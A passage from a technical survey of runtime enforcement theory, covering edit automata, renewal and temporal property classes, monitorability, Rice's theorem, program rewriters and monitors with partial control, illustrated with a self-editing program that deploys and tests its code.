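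The rule that a valid infinite execution needs infinitely many valid prefixes has one exception. After some prefix, the monitor may be able to determine that only one valid execution is still possible and that it is infinite. It can then stop reading the target's actions and insert the rest of that execution itself, in an endless loop. An artificial example is the property that holds only for the empty execution and for an endless run of `edit`. Once the program attempts its first edit, the monitor outputs edits forever, whatever the program does next, so it doesn't need to wait for another valid prefix.

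With this exception, the bound is exact. An edit automaton can enforce P̂ under the strict standard if and only if the empty execution satisfies P̂, an algorithm can decide P̂ for finite executions, and the following holds for every infinite execution σ:

- If σ is invalid, only finitely many of its prefixes are valid.
- If σ is valid, either infinitely many of its prefixes are valid, or σ has a prefix with which no other valid execution begins, and the monitor can compute σ from that prefix.

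Ligatti and colleagues think the exception adds little, and they only sketch the proof. In the exceptional case, the monitor makes the execution satisfy the property, but it has to take over from the program completely.

### A task that has to get done

Requirement 3 (completion of the task) satisfies the renewal condition. Once an infinite execution contains `done`, all its later prefixes are valid, and if it never contains `done`, none of its prefixes is valid. The monitor still cannot enforce the requirement, because if the program does nothing, the monitor has nothing to react to, and the resulting empty output violates requirement 3.

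Bauer and colleagues had assumed that the empty execution satisfies every property because, for the properties that interested them, not running the program is always acceptable. Later theorems show that this assumption is necessary. It excludes no useful safety properties, but it does exclude every liveness property that unconditionally requires something to happen, even though an edit automaton can insert actions.

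Making the requirement conditional avoids this obstacle. Instead of requiring every execution to contain an audit, Ligatti and colleagues use an "eventually audits" property, which requires a program to eventually perform an audit if it does anything at all. We can change requirement 3 in the same way. We add a seventh action, `assign`, with which the program takes on its task, and require that once the task is assigned, it is eventually done. The empty execution satisfies this requirement, which is still a renewal property, so an edit automaton can enforce it.

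The resulting monitor is disappointing because it does nothing to get the task done. If the program attempts `assign, edit, pass, deploy, done`, the monitor withholds the first four actions and releases all five at the end. If the program takes on the task and then edits and fails tests forever, the monitor withholds everything from `assign` onwards. The output still satisfies the recast requirement, because `assign` never appears in it. The monitor may even prevent the program from completing the task. If the program needs its new version in use before it can finish, withholding `deploy` means that `done` never comes.

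In the model, the monitor could also insert `done`, since `done` is a symbol it is free to output. In practice, it would have to do the task itself or falsely report it as done. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor cannot insert some actions, for instance because it lacks a secret key, and cannot withhold others, such as an e-mail whose reply the program is waiting for.

The following three properties are of the same formal kind, but whether withholding actions helps depends on why the owners want each one. An audit exists to keep unaudited actions from having consequences, and a monitor that withholds all actions until the audit achieves that. Withholding an edit until it passes its test makes sense for the same reason. But people who assign a task want the result, so to them an output in which the task was never assigned is no better than one in which it was never finished.

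### What happens to invalid executions

Ligatti and colleagues illustrated edit automata with an example for a small market, and proved that an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite executions. In *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, Bielova and Massacci (2008) tried to use this theorem to show that the example automaton enforces its policy. They could not, and concluded that the automata people write differ from the ones the theorem constructs.

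In the market, anyone who takes n apples must pay for n apples. A customer who pays first may look around before taking the apples. If a customer takes apples and does not pay immediately, the automaton issues a warning and aborts the transaction. Ligatti and colleagues stated this policy only in English, so Bielova and Massacci had to write the property down themselves. They found cases that the description leaves open, such as a customer who pays for one apple, browses, and then pays for two. They then built part of the automaton that the theorem prescribes and compared the outputs:

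| The customer attempts | Hand-written automaton | Automaton from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| `pay(1), take(1)` | `take(1), pay(1)` | `pay(1), take(1)` |
| `take(1), pay(2), take(2)` | `warn` | nothing |
| `take(1), browse, pay(2), take(2)` | `warn, take(2), pay(2)` | nothing |
| `pay(1), browse, pay(2), take(2), browse` | `browse, warn` | nothing |

Only the first execution is valid. The hand-written automaton reverses the order of its actions, which the policy permits because it treats the two orders as equivalent. On the invalid executions, the automaton from the theorem outputs the longest valid prefix, which here is always empty. It can never issue a warning, because it outputs only actions it has read and the customer never attempts `warn`. The hand-written automaton does issue warnings and, in the third case, goes on to sell two apples. From the English text, Bielova and Massacci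 had expected it to keep the harmless `browse` as well, but it does not.

To pinpoint the difference, they define a narrower class, late automata, which always output some prefix of what they have read. A late automaton is all-or-nothing if at each step it either releases everything it is withholding or suppresses the current action. They use the term "Ligatti automata" for all-or-nothing automata that release exactly when the sequence is valid. The theorem constructs only Ligatti automata, while the hand-written automaton is not even a late automaton.

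None of this contradicts the theorem, which guarantees only that some edit automaton enforces the property. Nor does it show that either automaton is wrong, since effective enforcement lets a monitor do anything with an invalid execution as long as the output is valid. But a programmer can't use the theorem to tell whether a handwritten monitor enforces its policy, or whether it repairs bad executions the way the owners want. The only repair in the theory is what Bielova and Massacci call "amputation". This matters in practice because people do specify such monitors themselves. In *Policy Enforcement via Program Monitoring*, Ligatti (2006) develops a language for specifying them alongside the theory.

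For requirement 1, the choice of repair can matter a lot. Suppose again that the program is about to perform `edit, deploy, rollback, done`. The automaton from the theorem lets `edit` through and withholds `deploy`. No later action can make the sequence valid, so it withholds the rest too, just as if it had halted the program. A hand-written monitor could drop only the `deploy` and output `edit, rollback, done`, which satisfies requirements 1, 2 and 3, provided that the program carries on as before when its `deploy` has no effect. Both monitors are sound and transparent enforcers of requirement 1.

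Bauer and colleagues once proposed ranking monitors that accept the same executions by the average edit distance between input and output, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. The monitor with the smaller average is better. In this example, the hand-written monitor makes one deletion and the other makes three. Bauer and colleagues' later definitions of enforcement do not include this comparison.

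Bielova and Massacci took a first step towards closing the gap by starting from a finite automaton that describes the policy, whereas the automaton in the theorem's proof has infinitely many states because each one stores the whole history. Some states of the finite automaton are marked as accepting. A finite execution is valid if it ends in an accepting state, and an infinite one if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. Any property that such an automaton describes is a renewal property. The monitor uses the same states and adds a queue for withheld actions, which it empties whenever it reaches an accepting state. For requirement 2, two states are enough. An `edit` leads to "open", a `pass` or `rollback` leads back to "settled", and only "settled" is accepting. Programmers can build this monitor directly from the policy and know that it enforces the policy, but it still amputates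 invalid executions.

For requirement 2, no strictly transparent monitor can do otherwise. Whatever the program has attempted so far, its next action could be a `pass` or a `rollback`, and either would make the execution valid. The monitor's output so far must fit both cases, so it cannot contain anything that the program has not attempted. It must also be valid by itself, in case the program stops, and it must include every prefix that was valid when the monitor read it. Only the longest valid prefix meets all these conditions. A monitor has a choice of repairs in the market and under requirement 1 because a violation there can be final, which is never the case under requirement 2. If owners want the monitor to roll back an edit that keeps failing its tests, it will sometimes roll back an edit that was about to pass.

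## Which temporal properties can be detected and which can be enforced

Ligatti and colleagues define renewal properties by their valid prefixes, but people who verify programs usually write requirements in temporal logic, where □p means that p always holds and ◇p means that p holds at some point. Requirements 2, 3 and 4 are liveness properties, yet an edit automaton can enforce requirement 2, only a conditional version of requirement 3, and not requirement 4. Their temporal formulas explain much of this difference and also show which requirements a monitor can check without intervening.

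### Six classes of properties

Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted temporal properties of infinite executions into a hierarchy called the safety-progress classification. *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2010) extended it to finite executions and used it to compare monitors that report violations with monitors that prevent them.

Each property in the four basic classes is defined by a set ψ of finite executions. An infinite execution satisfies a safety property if all its prefixes are in ψ, and a guarantee property if at least one is. For a response property, infinitely many prefixes must be in ψ, and for a persistence property, all but finitely many. Properties in the other two classes combine these with "and" and "or".

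| Class | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | □p | No `deploy` unless a test has passed since the last `edit` (requirement 1) |
| Guarantee | ◇p | The task is done at some point (requirement 3) |
| Obligation | combinations of safety and guarantee, such as □p ∨ ◇q | The program never edits itself, or it does its task at some point |
| Response | □◇p | Tests pass again and again |
| Persistence | ◇□p | From some point on, no test fails (requirement 4) |
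| Reactivity | combinations of response and persistence, such as □◇p ∨ ◇□q | Tests pass again and again, or from some point on the program stops editing itself |

The classes are nested. Obligation contains safety and guarantee, response and persistence each contain obligation, and reactivity contains everything that linear temporal logic can express. Requirement 5 (the success rate) is outside the hierarchy because it is not a property.

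Requirement 2 (an answer to every edit) has the formula □(`edit` → ◇(`pass` ∨ `rollback`)). It is a response property, although it isn't written in the form □◇p. One answer settles all earlier edits, so in an infinite execution the formula is equivalent to "again and again, no edit is waiting for an answer". In scheduling, weak fairness is also a response property, since it requires that again and again the process either runs or is unable to run. Strong fairness is a reactivity property and has the same form as the reactivity example in the table.

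### "Again and again" and "from some point on"

Falcone and colleagues call a property enforceable if every invalid infinite execution has only finitely many valid prefixes. Such an execution has a longest valid prefix, which the monitor can output in its place. From this they conclude that the enforceable properties are exactly the response properties.

A monitor can enforce "tests pass again and again" if a finite execution counts as valid when it is empty or ends in `pass`. The monitor withholds actions until the next `pass` and then releases them, so it never has to predict whether another `pass` will come.

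Requirement 4 (an end to failed tests) has no such event. Suppose that the program fails a test and a strictly transparent monitor withholds the failure. If every later test passes, the whole execution is valid, so the monitor must eventually release the failure. The program may then fail another test right afterwards. Again, all later tests might pass, so the monitor must eventually release this failure too. For any such monitor, there is therefore an execution in which each new failure comes just after the release of the previous one, and the output violates the requirement because it contains infinitely many failures.

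Falcone and colleagues make the same point with the property that only the action a occurs from some point on. The monitor would have to observe the entire infinite execution before it could determine when to release the actions.

Their result assumes that the monitor's memory is finite but has no fixed limit. A monitor with a fixed number of states can enforce less. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021) cite a result by Beauquier and colleagues about regular properties, which are those that a finite automaton can recognize. A finite-state edit automaton can enforce such a property only if every cycle in the recognizing automaton passes through an accepting state. Otherwise the program could repeat a cycle any number of times before its execution became valid, and the monitor would have to remember every action until then. The automaton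 for Requirement 2 has a cycle with no accepting state, because the program can fail any number of tests while an edit awaits its answer. The restriction suits the industrial controllers that Lanotte and colleagues study, which repeat a short loop of reading sensors, computing and sending commands.

### What a passive monitor can settle

Sometimes a monitor only has to report whether the program meets a requirement. In *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, Cassar (2018) calls this role passive because the monitor receives events and gives verdicts without altering the execution.

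A verdict is final if no continuation could overturn it. In 2006 Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks called a property P monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, a final verdict is still possible:

∀ σ : ∃ μ : (∀ ν : σμν ⊨ P) ∨ (∀ ν : σμν ⊭ P).

Here σ and μ are finite executions, and ν is any finite or infinite continuation, including the empty one. If some σ has no such μ, the monitor can stop after σ because it will never report anything.

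Requirement 1 (no untested deployment) is monitorable because `edit, deploy` refutes it at any point in the run. Requirement 3 (completion of the task) is also monitorable, because `done` confirms it. Falcone and colleagues prove that all obligation properties are monitorable. They show that safety and guarantee properties are monitorable, and that combining monitorable properties with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another monitorable property.

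Requirement 2 is not monitorable because, after any finite execution, the program could satisfy it by rolling back and stopping, or violate it by editing itself and stopping. "Tests pass again and again" is not monitorable either, since after any finite execution the passes may continue forever or cease. Nor is requirement 4, because the failures may still end after any finite number of failed tests, and more may follow any run of successes.

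The definition is quite generous, because it requires only that a final verdict remain *possible*. If the program never does its task, a monitor for requirement 3 never reports a verdict. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* uses the example of a requirement that failure never occurs and success is eventually reached. This requirement is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, since a failure could refute it at any moment. But a monitor can never confirm the requirement, because a failure might still follow the success, and it can never detect that success will not come. Stricter definitions, which accept only certain safety properties, exclude this requirement.

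Adding a prohibition can even make an unmonitorable requirement monitorable. Falcone and colleagues give the example of a server that must acknowledge every request, which is a form of requirement 2. If a client also may not send a second request before the first is acknowledged, the combined property is monitorable, because two requests in a row refute it. But the monitor is still no better at detecting a missing acknowledgement. So it seems wiser to ask which violations a monitor can detect than whether a property is monitorable.

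### Enforceable but not detectable, and the reverse

A monitor can enforce some properties whose satisfaction or violation it cannot detect. For example, no finite prefix of an execution confirms or refutes "tests pass again and again", yet an edit automaton can enforce it. Detection would require determining what the program itself will do over an unlimited future, whereas an enforcing monitor only has to keep its own output valid, which it can do by withholding actions until they can be released without making that output invalid.

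Some properties are also monitorable but not enforceable, such as the conjunction of requirements 1 and 4. An untested `deploy` would refute the conjunction at any time, so it is monitorable. It is not enforceable, because a program that never deploys can still force the monitor to release one failed test after another. Requirement 4 alone is neither monitorable nor enforceable.

### Verdicts on runs that stop midway

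A temporal formula such as □◇p describes infinite executions, but programs stop, so we have to decide whether an execution that ends early counts as valid. This choice affects both detection and enforcement.

A monitor checking the obligation property "the program never edits itself, or it does its task at some point" might have only the verdicts "true", "false" and "unknown". It would give "unknown" for both `pass, pass` and `edit, pass`, even though the first execution would satisfy the property if the program stopped there and the second would violate it. Following earlier work on runtime verification, Falcone and colleagues split "unknown" into "currently true" and "currently false", depending on whether the execution would satisfy the property if it ended now.

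They also propose a different definition of monitorability, by which a monitor must never give the same verdict to a valid and an invalid finite execution. What is monitorable then depends on the verdicts available:

- With "false" and "unknown", exactly the safety properties are monitorable.
- With "true" and "unknown", exactly the guarantee properties are.
- With all three, a property is monitorable if it belongs to either of these classes.
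- With four verdicts, every reactivity property is monitorable.

The last step appears to gain a lot, but "currently false" is a weaker verdict. For requirement 2 it means only that an edit is waiting for its answer, and the next `pass` reverses it. If the verdict alternates forever, the observer never reaches a final verdict on requirement 4. The four verdicts are still useful for building enforcing monitors, because each corresponds to something the monitor can do. The monitor stores the program's actions while the verdict is currently false, and lets them through, along with any it has stored, when the verdict is currently true. It halts the program if the verdict is finally false, and can switch itself off to save overhead if the verdict is finally true.

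Whether nontrivial guarantee properties can be enforced depends only on how the empty execution is treated. If a guarantee property holds for a finite execution, it holds for all continuations. Every execution continues the empty one, so a guarantee property that the empty execution satisfies is trivial, meaning it holds for every execution. Ligatti and colleagues require the monitor's output to be valid even when the program does nothing, so under their definition no edit automaton can enforce a nontrivial guarantee property. Falcone and colleagues count these properties, including requirement 3, as enforceable because their monitor may output nothing when no prefix is valid. They suggest that an implementation could tag such an empty output as incorrect.

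The conditional version of requirement 3, an obligation property, avoids the dispute because the empty execution satisfies it.

Likewise, the monitor for "tests pass again and again" depended on counting a finite execution as valid when it ends in `pass`. If we instead counted every finite execution as a violation because it contains only finitely many passes, even an empty output would be invalid, and no monitor could enforce the property. Requirement 4 is unenforceable whichever finite executions we count as valid, because the argument that the monitor must release one failure after another uses only infinite executions.

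### Two response properties together

Combining response properties causes a further difficulty. In the earlier program with two separately tested modules, A and B, the requirement that every edit of a module eventually gets its `pass` is a response property for each module alone and, over infinite executions, for both together. But if a finite execution counts as valid only when neither module has an edit waiting, the combined requirement, like the one on open resources, is not a renewal property.

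Falcone and colleagues' criterion includes only the half of the renewal condition about invalid executions. The two modules meet this criterion because an edit that never gets its `pass` makes all later prefixes invalid. They fail the half about valid executions because their edits can overlap forever.

The conjunction also fails Falcone and colleagues' definition of a response property for finite and infinite executions together, which requires a valid infinite execution to have infinitely many valid prefixes. So the conjunction is enforceable by their criterion but is not a response property by their definition, which contradicts their claim that the two classes are the same. The error seems to be in their proof, which converts an enforceable property into an automaton with a separate acceptance condition for each conjunct, although their definition of a response automaton allows only one.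 Several such conditions can be merged into one without changing which infinite executions are valid, but merging them changes which finite executions are valid.

Their definition of what an enforcing monitor must do covers only finite inputs, so it does not expose the problem. After each step of the overlapping edits, the monitor has output nothing, which is the longest valid prefix so far. It becomes apparent only over the whole infinite execution that a faultless program has produced no output.

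A more lenient verdict makes the property enforceable again. Under this verdict, the monitor sets a checkpoint once each module has had a moment since the last checkpoint with no edits waiting for a `pass`, even if those moments differ. If the program attempts `edit A, edit B, pass A, edit A, pass B`, A had no waiting edits after its `pass` and B has none now, so the monitor releases all five actions. If every edit gets its `pass`, the monitor keeps setting checkpoints and eventually releases every action. But if the program stops after these five actions, the second edit of A has taken effect without a test. The owners must either tolerate such endings or keep the stricter verdict, under which the monitor may freeze a program even though every edit would get its `pass`.

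### Detecting, halting and editing compared

Each row of the table below covers the properties that belong to that class but to no smaller one. The "Detecting" column uses Pnueli and Zaks's definition of monitorability. The other two columns use the strict standard of Ligatti and colleagues, under which the monitor must leave valid executions unchanged and every output, even an empty one, must be valid. We assume that the monitor can stop every action and that an algorithm can decide whether any finite execution is valid. We exclude the artificial properties for which an edit automaton takes over from the program completely.

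| Class | Detecting | Halting | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes, and every violation shows | Yes, if the empty execution is valid | Yes, if the empty execution is valid |
| Guarantee | Yes, and every success shows | No | No, though Falcone and colleagues accept an empty output and answer yes |
| Obligation | Yes, but some violations and successes never show | No | Yes, if the empty execution is valid |
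| Response | Some, such as requirement 2 with a ban on a second edit before the first is answered | No | Yes, if the empty execution is valid |
| Persistence | Some, such as requirements 1 and 4 together | No | No |
| Reactivity | Some | No | No |

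## What the monitor can compute, control and know about the program

An edit automaton can withhold or insert any action, which is more control than most real monitors have. Unlike a real monitor, though, it has no information about the program, so it must handle any sequence of actions. Both are limited to what an algorithm can compute.

### Rice's theorem

Suppose each `deploy` contained the code it puts into use, and the owners forbade the program to deploy code that never halts. This is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it exactly, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Hamlen and colleagues report that Mahesh Viswanathan accounted for such cases in his 2000 doctoral thesis by adding to Schneider's condition the requirement that an algorithm be able to decide whether any given finite execution is valid.

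Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, extends Turing's result beyond halting. If a requirement concerns only what programs compute, and some programs meet it while others don't, no algorithm can decide from the code of an arbitrary program whether it meets the requirement. Requirement 1 (no untested deployment) shows why. Take any program M that performs none of our six actions, and build a second program that runs M and then, if M halts, performs `deploy`. The second program violates requirement 1 if and only if M halts. An algorithm that could check requirement 1 by reading code would therefore solve the halting problem.

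The theorem doesn't cover requirements on how a program computes. For example, an algorithm can check whether a program halts within 100 steps. The program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, so the algorithm simulates it for 100 steps on every possible input of that length.

Rice's theorem doesn't affect a monitor for requirement 1, because the monitor only has to check each `deploy` when the program attempts it. But to enforce the ban on deploying code that never halts, a monitor has to predict what the new code will do. The owners could replace this ban with a stricter rule that the new code must finish a trial run within a million steps. A monitor can check that, but it will also reject slow code that would have finished.

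### Static analysis, monitoring and rewriting

Hamlen and colleagues compared monitoring with two other ways of enforcing a policy. A static analysis reads a program's code and accepts or rejects the program before it runs. A rewriter changes the code before it runs and does not intervene afterwards. To compare the three fairly, they also gave the monitor access to the code by making the code the first event of every execution.

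Static analysis enforces exactly the policies that an algorithm can decide from the code. A monitor can run the same analysis as soon as the program is loaded, so it can enforce all of these policies too, except the one that no program satisfies. It can also enforce policies that static analysis cannot, such as requirement 1 or Hamlen and colleagues' example, a ban on writing to the boot sector of a disk.

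With Viswanathan's condition added, Schneider's conditions describe the policies for which an algorithm can detect every program that violates them, though it may search forever if the program complies. Computer scientists call these policies co-recursively enumerable. The algorithm finds a violation by checking the program's finite executions one by one. The converse also holds, because a monitor can run any such algorithm on the program's code in the background, one step for each step of the program, and reject the execution when the search succeeds. This monitor formally meets all the conditions, but the search may succeed long after the program has done the damage.

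Hamlen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. A program declares with `release` that it will no longer use the resource, and the service can then lend it to another program. The policy requires these declarations to be true. A monitor could block `release` whenever the program might still use the resource afterwards, but no algorithm can determine this for every program. The monitor could instead wait for a `use` after a `release`. Both checks identify the same programs as violating the policy, so the policy meets the conditions. But by the time the second check finds a violation, another program may already have the resource, and the service cannot stop the first one from using it.

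They therefore count a policy as enforceable by a monitor only if a rewriter can enforce it as well. A rewriter is an algorithm R that turns every program M into a program R(M) such that

1. P(R(M)), and
2. P(M) ⇒ M ≈ R(M),

where ≈ means that two programs are equivalent. These conditions are soundness and transparency, applied to programs instead of executions. Since R(M) must itself satisfy the policy, the monitor's interventions now count as part of the behavior that the policy judges. This also excludes policies that forbid the intervention. A monitor that can only halt programs, for instance, cannot enforce a ban on halting.

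Rewriters can enforce some policies that these monitors cannot. Suppose a directory contains a file whose existence must stay secret, and a program complies if it behaves exactly as it would if the file weren't there. A rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the rewriter doesn't have to determine whether the original program would have reacted to it, as a monitor would. A monitor could run the program twice in parallel, with and without the file, but two equivalent runs need not match step by step, so it might wait forever for one run to catch up with the other.

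Each example in the table is out of reach for the mechanism in the row above it.

| Mechanism | Policies it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Those that an algorithm can decide from the code | The program halts within 100 steps |
| Monitoring | Those whose violators an algorithm can expose, provided that a rewriter can enforce them too | No writing to the boot sector |
| Rewriting | Those for which some R meets both conditions | The secret file |

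### What rewriting cannot do

How much rewriting adds to static analysis depends on which programs count as equivalent. If an algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent, rewriting adds nothing for policies that judge executions one at a time, because static analysis could check such a policy by rewriting the program and comparing the result with the original. The original complies if and only if the two are equivalent.

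Even under more generous notions of equivalence, there are policies that no rewriter can enforce. Hamlen and colleagues prove this for the policy that a program must halt on at least one input, where programs are equivalent if they halt on the same inputs. This policy resembles the claim that our program *might* finish its task. Suppose a rewriter could enforce it. To find out whether a program M ever halts, we could build a program M′ that takes a number i and an input for M. M′ runs M on this input for i steps, then halts if M has halted and loops forever otherwise.

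When we rewrite M′, the resulting program must halt on at least one input, and we can find such an input by running the program on all inputs for more and more steps. It consists of a number j and an input x. If M halts on x within j steps, we have our answer. If it doesn't, M′ loops on this input while its rewritten version halts, so the rewriter has changed what M′ does. By the second condition, M′ must then have violated the policy, which means that M never halts. This procedure would decide whether M ever halts, which no algorithm can do for every program.

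If requirement 3 (completion of the task) is the only requirement, a rewriter can meet it by replacing every program with one that performs `done` and nothing else. But no rewriter can make every program finish on all inputs and also preserve the results of the programs that already do. The proof is a diagonal argument. Suppose R is such a rewriter. Number all programs M₁, M₂, and so on, and let D be the program that takes a number n, runs R(Mₙ) on n and adds one to the result. D always finishes, because R(Mₙ) does, so R must preserve D's results. But D is one of the numbered programs, say Mₖ, and on input k its result is one more than that of R(Mₖ), so R has not preserved it.

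Static analysis can enforce more policies if the supplier of a program must also supply a proof that it complies. In this approach, called proof-carrying code, the supplier does the hard part, finding the proof, and the recipient only checks it. An algorithm can check the proof in finite time, even if no algorithm could decide from the code alone whether programs comply with the policy.

### Limited memory

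Monitors with little memory can enforce fewer policies, even if their computing power is unlimited. Hamlen and colleagues describe Philip Fong's work (2004) on monitors that record which actions have occurred, but not in what order or how often. Such a monitor cannot enforce requirement 1. It should allow a `deploy` after `edit, pass` but not after `pass, edit`, yet it has recorded the same two actions in both cases. A monitor with no memory can only ban certain actions outright.

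Requirement 1 needs one bit of memory, but other policies need unbounded memory. In an example from Basin and colleagues, each of a program's ordinary actions has an action that undoes it, and after a `fail` the program must undo its work in reverse order before it continues. After `a, b, fail`, it must perform `undo b` and then `undo a`. The monitor has to store all the actions the program may still have to undo, and no finite automaton can do this for arbitrarily long sequences.

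### Actions that a monitor can only observe

This policy also shows how being unable to prevent an action limits what a monitor can enforce. Basin and colleagues divide a system's actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent by halting the system, and a set O of actions that it can only observe. O includes clock ticks and may include administrative actions, such as giving a user a new role, which most monitors can observe but not prevent.

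Suppose the program attempts `a, b, fail, undo b, fail, undo a`. The second `fail` violates the policy because the program hasn't finished undoing its work. If `fail` is controllable, the monitor halts the program just before the second one. If `fail` is a hardware fault that the monitor can only observe, it detects the violation too late to prevent it. It couldn't have halted the program earlier, because after `undo b` the program might have gone on to `undo a` and complied. Making this one action uncontrollable therefore makes the policy unenforceable, although it is still a safety property in the ordinary sense.

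To capture the difference, Basin and colleagues generalize the definition of safety. Let U be the set of executions that can occur at all, for instance those in which time never stops, together with their finite prefixes. A property P is a safety property relative to U and O if, for every σ in U,

σ ⊭ P ⇒ ∃ i ≥ 0 : (σᵢ does not end in an action from O) ∧ (∀ β : σᵢβ ∉ P ∩ U).

Every violation must thus have a prefix that is beyond repair and ends in an action the monitor could have prevented, or is empty. Provided that an algorithm can decide which finite executions belong to U, a monitor that can only halt the system can enforce P if and only if

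1. P is a safety property relative to U and O,
2. an algorithm can decide which finite sequences are beginnings of valid executions in U, and
3. the empty execution satisfies P.

If all actions are controllable and every sequence can occur, these conditions reduce to those that Ligatti and colleagues gave for truncation automata. A rule that sets a maximum wait in seconds fails the first condition, because a clock tick completes the violation and the monitor cannot stop the clock. A monitor that can control neither the clock nor `fail` can still enforce the rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a `fail`, because it only has to block `login`.

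To enforce requirement 1, the monitor likewise needs to control only `deploy`, but it must observe every `edit` and every `pass`. If the program can deploy code in a way that the monitor can observe but not block, the monitor can only report violations that occur that way.

Determining whether a policy is enforceable can itself be hard. If a finite automaton or a formula of linear temporal logic describes the policy, an algorithm can decide the question and, if the policy is enforceable, construct the monitor. Basin and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. If the formula can also contain time limits, the memory needed may grow exponentially. For policies that need a stack, like the one about undoing work, no algorithm can decide the question in general, even if the monitor controls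 every action.

### Blocking an action and pretending that it happened

Edit automata need stronger control, because they have to make a withheld action look to the program as if it has taken effect. Ligatti and colleagues themselves pointed out that this fails for e-mail. Suppose a program sends a message and waits for the reply, and the monitor must see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to allow the message. No reply will come if the monitor withholds the message, but the monitor can't take the message back once it has been sent.

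Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, distinguish four kinds of action:

| Kind | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor insert it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an e-mail |
| Insertable | No | Yes | A delay before a request |
| Observable | No | No | A clock tick |

In these terms, Schneider assumed that all actions are suppressible, and Ligatti and colleagues that all are controllable. Basin and colleagues allow suppressible and observable actions. (The word "suppressible" can mislead here. Ligatti and colleagues call sending an e-mail "unsuppressible", because a monitor cannot pretend that the message has gone out. Khoury and Hallé call it suppressible because the monitor can block it.)

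A monitor that withholds actions until they are valid must block each action and insert it later, so all of these actions must be controllable. For requirement 2 (an answer to every edit), this means `edit` above all. If an edit takes effect as soon as the program makes it, the monitor has already let through an unanswered edit, and the program may stop there. Even if the monitor can withhold edits, the test results may come from a separate service that the monitor can only observe. In that case, when the program attempts `edit, fail, edit, pass`, the `fail` appears in the output before the first edit. The output no longer matches the input, so the monitor is transparent only if the owners don't care about the order.

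### Programs that wait for results

The e-mail is an extreme case, but most programs call a function and wait for its result before they do anything else. Ligatti and Reddy point out that even a program that reads a value and prints it is outside the model of edit automata. An edit automaton could hold back the read until it sees what the program prints, but the program can't print the value until it has read it.

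Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, proposed mandatory results automata for such programs. The monitor stands between the program and the system that executes its actions. Actions come from the program and results from the system, and the monitor has to respond to each of them at once, either by sending an action to the system or by returning a result to the program. Its transition function is

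δ: Q × E → Q × E,

where E contains both actions and results. Unlike an edit automaton's transition function, this one has no empty output, so the monitor cannot take in an action and remain silent.

In one of their examples, the program attempts `shutdown`, and the monitor opens a confirmation window instead. If the user clicks "OK", the monitor sends `shutdown` to the system, and if the user cancels, it returns an empty result to the program. In another, the program requests a directory listing. The monitor forwards the request, receives a list with the files `foo.txt` and `.hidden`, and returns only `foo.txt` to the program. The rewriter protected the secret file this way, so a monitor can provide the same protection if it may change results as well as actions.

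These automata can do more than halting monitors, but they cannot postpone decisions as edit automata do. To withhold an action while the program keeps running, the monitor would have to invent a result. An invented result might work for an `edit`, where the program expects only a confirmation, but not for a test, because the program's next step depends on whether the code really passed.

*Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) showed that monitors of this kind enforce all safety policies and more, including some nontrivial liveness policies. This is less of an exception to Schneider's theorem than it appears, because executions in this model include the monitor's own actions. Under the policy on directory listings, an execution that ends just after the monitor receives a request is invalid, and becomes valid when the monitor forwards the request. The policy is therefore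 not prefix closed, so it is not a safety property. But the monitor can meet this requirement by itself. The policy doesn't require the program to achieve anything, and it even allows the system never to return a listing.

### Monitors that cause actions

A monitor with a clock, unlike an edit automaton, can also act when the program does nothing. Basin and colleagues mention that a monitor may generate its own clock ticks, but in their model it can respond only by halting the system. From 2022 onward, François Hublet, Basin and others developed monitors that can cause actions before a deadline. These monitors enforce policies written in first-order temporal logic, which can refer to data, as in "for every user".

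For example, a halting monitor cannot enforce the rule that each `request` must lead to a `deliver` within three time units, but a monitor that can perform `deliver` itself can. It waits until the last moment before the deadline and performs `deliver` only if the program has not, so it never interferes with a program that delivers on time.

This also removes an obstacle to enforcing requirement 2. Without a deadline, an edit automaton cannot insert a `rollback` transparently, because the next action might be a `pass`. If the owners require an answer within an hour, a `pass` after the hour no longer counts, so a monitor that inserts the `rollback` at the last moment changes no valid execution. This monitor also doesn't have to withhold the edit, and it ensures that the edit gets an answer, which a monitor that withholds the edit does not.

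The monitor still has to be able to take the action. Rolling back requires only a copy of the old code, but to enforce a deadline for requirement 3, the monitor would have to be able to do the task itself.

### Knowing the program

No monitor can enforce the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens if the monitor has to work for arbitrary programs. But if we know that a particular program always closes its files, the rule holds for it without intervention. *Enforcing More with Less* (Mallios, Bauer and colleagues) uses this example to introduce target-specific enforcement, in which a monitor has to work for only one program.

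The same knowledge can justify an intervention. Halting our program at its hundredth failed test guarantees requirement 4 (an end to failed tests), but in general it isn't transparent. If we know that this program will run and fail tests forever once it has failed a hundred, then halting it is transparent, because every execution the monitor cuts short would have violated the requirement.

Hamlen and colleagues' monitor has the program's entire code, which their model treats as the first event of the execution. In this model, even the requirement that a program must halt has the form of a safety property, because a program that won't halt violates it at that first event. However, the monitor has no algorithm to recognize the violation. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from code how a program will behave, though people can prove facts about particular programs, at least until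 a program changes its code. They can also build a model of the system and compute a monitor from it, as designers of shields do.

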